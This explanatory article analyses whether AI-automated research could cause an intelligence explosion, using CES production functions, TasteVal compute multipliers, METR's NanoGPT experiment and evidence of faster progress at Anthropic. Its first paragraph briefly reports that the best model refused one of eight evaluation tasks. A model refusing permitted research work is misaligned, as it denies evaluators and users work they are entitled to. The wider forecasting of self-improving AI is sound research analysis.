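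The 24 experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each task, and the best human attempt on each task became the standard. If a model needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a score that took the best expert 40, its "compute multiplier" is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Multipliers often differed by orders of magnitude between tasks, so this average doesn't mean it beat the best expert on every task. The average covers seven of the eight tasks because the model refused to do the other one.

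We can add this multiplier, M, to the CES function:

F = [γ(M × K)^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

If σ is below 1, the ceiling on research effort rises in proportion to M. With γ at one half and σ at 0.5, unlimited labour can at most double research effort when M is 1, but can raise it 4.6-fold when M is 2.3. So better judgement can ease a compute bottleneck even if compute and labour are complements, just as software that reduces the compute each experiment needs can. But TasteVal doesn't measure σ, because a multiplier of 2.3 is possible at any elasticity.

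The compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, up from every 14 months before that. Jaffe and Sherburn put the new rate into the AI Futures Project's model, which raised the chance that better judgement alone could cause an intelligence explosion from 51% to 88%. They describe this as a naive extrapolation.

However, the models' final scores have improved at the same rate throughout, doubling every 14.6 months relative to the experts. Both trends are possible because extra compute often adds little towards the end of a run, so a slightly better result can be equivalent to many hours of chip time. It is hard to say which trend better reflects a laboratory's progress, since the scores don't measure algorithmic efficiency.

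There are also reasons to expect a smaller multiplier in frontier research. TasteVal's tasks fit on one chip and have a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, two models' multipliers fell by about half, although four tasks are too few for a statistically significant result. The multiplier also measures time on one chip, so a value of 2 means finishing in half the time, not with half as many chips.

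TasteVal gives researchers a problem to work on, so it doesn't test whether AI systems can choose good problems. They seem to be worse at this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them to be useful. This kind of judgement is hard to score because experts often disagree. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and estimates that human researchers agree with the test's answers only 77% of the time.

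### More thinking from the same model

One part of TasteVal comes closer to measuring σ. Jaffe and Sherburn used one model, Claude Opus 5.0, and varied how much it thought. In the most demanding of four settings, the model had to keep working while an experiment ran, until it produced at least 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text) or the experiment finished. It often predicted results in advance and set conditions for stopping an experiment.

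The elasticity describes this trade-off. The table shows how much compute a laboratory needs to keep its research effort constant as its labour grows, with γ at one half.

| Amount of labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.71 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 67% | 58% | 50% | 34% |
| 4 times | 57% | 41% | 25% | none |
| 100 times | 50% | 22% | 1% | none |

If σ is 0.5, doubling labour cuts the compute needed for the same result by a third, and no amount of extra labour can cut it by more than half. If σ is 2, quadrupling labour can replace compute entirely, which is hard to believe of real experiments.

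The compute multiplier rose with each increase in thinking. The most demanding setting was 1.38 times as efficient as the second most demanding, so it needed 28% less compute for the same result. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped at all. Even with an exact figure, estimating σ would require a precise measure of how much labour the extra thinking represents, because a 28% saving in compute takes 61% more labour if σ is 0.5 and 32% more if σ is 2. A more useful experiment would increase thinking 10-fold and then 100-fold to see how quickly the savings shrink.

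The extra thinking raised the total cost of a run by 53%. The newer Opus 5.5 performed about as well without it, at a lower cost. On these tasks, using a better model was a less expensive way to save compute than having an older model think more.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether models can predict an experiment's result without running it. They used 1,173 experiments from four of the tasks and told each model the results of earlier experiments in the same run. The best models closed about half the gap between guessing the previous score and the most accurate prediction that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap around October 2030. A laboratory could then skip many experiments, but it would learn the least from the predictable ones anyway.

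### Running out of ideas

In July 2026 METR tested what happens when the same AI does more work. Its agents tried to improve NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as quickly as possible. The volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to 86 seconds. METR gave each of six agents up to $10,000 for AI labour and experiments.

METR summarised the results as an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and human researchers would make equal progress. The agent is better value only below that budget. METR estimated from interviews with two contributors that people need about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour, for each 1% improvement. On that basis, the horizon was $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. Two older models found no real improvements. Opus 4.8 ended with an improvement of about 1.5%, while $10,000 of human labour would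 have bought about 4%.

Progress slowed sharply but didn't stop. For the newer models, each doubling of spending still added a similar improvement. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, which mostly changed the same few settings. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's, and would have rejected the rest, mostly because they were too closely fitted to this contest.

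The slowdown is weak evidence for a compute bottleneck, because the agents could use 32 chips throughout. Their spending on labour and experiments rose together, so the CES function predicts that research effort rose in proportion, whatever σ is. The slowdown therefore reflects a shortage of new ideas from the same model. If METR had held compute constant and increased only AI labour, progress would also have slowed, and this could easily have been mistaken for evidence of a low σ. A randomised test therefore needs a group that gets more of both inputs.

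The two contributors had set 25 records and spent roughly $7,000 on compute. They reported an average of 24 hours of work for six of those records. If the others took as long, their labour was worth about $90,000 in total, and compute made up less than a tenth of the combined cost. One of them told METR that ideas were the bottleneck, not compute. For the agents, experiments made up about 70–90% of the cost. If cheap AI labour reduces labour's share of spending this much, compute and labour look like complements. But METR thinks its agents ran many wasteful experiments because the chips were always available, so they were not choosing the cheapest mix of the two.

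The test also left out the strongest models then available, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 18 models in a related contest to improve the method for adjusting a model's weights during training. Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap to the human record, compared with 54% for Opus 5, 39% for Opus 4.8 and 8% for GPT-5.5. The runs lasted from less than a day to almost nine days, so this isn't a fair test of ability with equal resources, but it does suggest that better models keep finding improvements for longer.

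Neither people nor AI systems produced anything very original in TasteVal. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI model to classify 540 of the models' submissions, and it found none with a major component that was new to the literature. Among the human submissions, 92% used or combined existing methods and the other 8% modified one. Forty hours of chip time may be too little for a major discovery, so these results don't show that the models could never make one.

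### Faster progress at Anthropic

Experiments on small tasks can't show what happens when a whole company gets more AI labour. The closest evidence is METR's November 2026 finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, probably mostly because of AI. The finding applies to well-specified tasks, and METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

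Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that this rules out the strongest views about compute bottlenecks, because progress doubled in speed without running into one. He thinks a bottleneck could still appear later, which he always considered more plausible. He therefore changed his mind only slightly about how much extra labour adds to research effort, but much more about how quickly better models add labour.

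Even the first conclusion is doubtful if Anthropic's experimental compute was also growing. The table shows how much labour it takes to double research effort when γ is one half. Tripling compute roughly matches a year of recent growth in the world's AI chips.

| σ | Labour needed with the same compute | Labour needed with three times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | impossible | 1.6 times |
| 0.5 | unlimited | 1.5 times |
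| 0.71 | 5.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 1 | 4 times | 1.3 times |
| 2 | 3.3 times | 1.2 times |

If research effort doubled while compute stayed constant, that would rule out a σ of 0.3 and make 0.5 very unlikely. If compute tripled, a doubling would be possible at every elasticity in the table, and the amounts of labour required would be too similar to tell the elasticities apart. Even at a σ of 0.3, AI could account for most of the doubling by adding labour, because tripling compute alone would raise research effort by only 30%.

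Progress can also speed up because it becomes easier. Davidson gives the example of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful answers and produced large gains when companies began using it more. To estimate σ from the Anthropic data, METR would need to separate this effect from the growth of labour and compute. Anthropic could take a simpler approach and hold some teams' experimental compute constant while giving them better AI.

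### Naam's sceptical case

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, accepts that AI already helps to improve itself but doubts that this can become an explosion. In September 2026, before METR's assessment, he argued in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026) that the feedback loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He cited sharply diminishing returns and the exponentially growing resources needed to maintain the present pace. He also saw no signs of runaway acceleration, but said that he could be wrong and that better data were needed.

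Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold at about 15% more research effort per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so Naam's figure implies that each point currently adds only 1.5–3%. That is consistent with Cunningham and colleagues' formula if AI labour accounts for about a tenth of research spending. The NanoGPT results and the steady growth of final scores in TasteVal also support Naam.

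Newer evidence weakens his claim that progress isn't accelerating. In addition to METR's finding at Anthropic, OpenAI has published the prediction error of 13 models on text from its own code, measured after pretraining and before any further training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that this error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. But larger training runs also reduce the error, so the faster improvement doesn't show that the loop could sustain itself without more compute.

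TasteVal challenges Naam's figure more directly. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6-point rise on the capabilities index, which is about 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues' calculation leaves this out, because in their model a better AI adds only to research labour. If AI systems directed all experiments, and experiments made up half of research spending, better judgement would add about 7.5% to research effort per point. Together with Naam's 1.5–3%, this would leave the loop 1.4 to 1.7 times too weak, rather than 5 to 10 times.

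Jaffe and Sherburn find that a fully automated laboratory could pass the threshold over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the value of smarter AI labour. A laboratory where a third of research spending still went to people would pass only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. Both results assume that judgement improves as quickly in frontier research as it does on TasteVal's single chip.

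The elasticity determines how long such a loop could last. If σ is below 1 and AI labour grows faster than judgement improves, the compute multiplier eventually has to sustain the acceleration by itself. At 15% per point, the multiplier would be almost exactly at the threshold for doing so. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 22%, so the loop could either fade or continue to accelerate.
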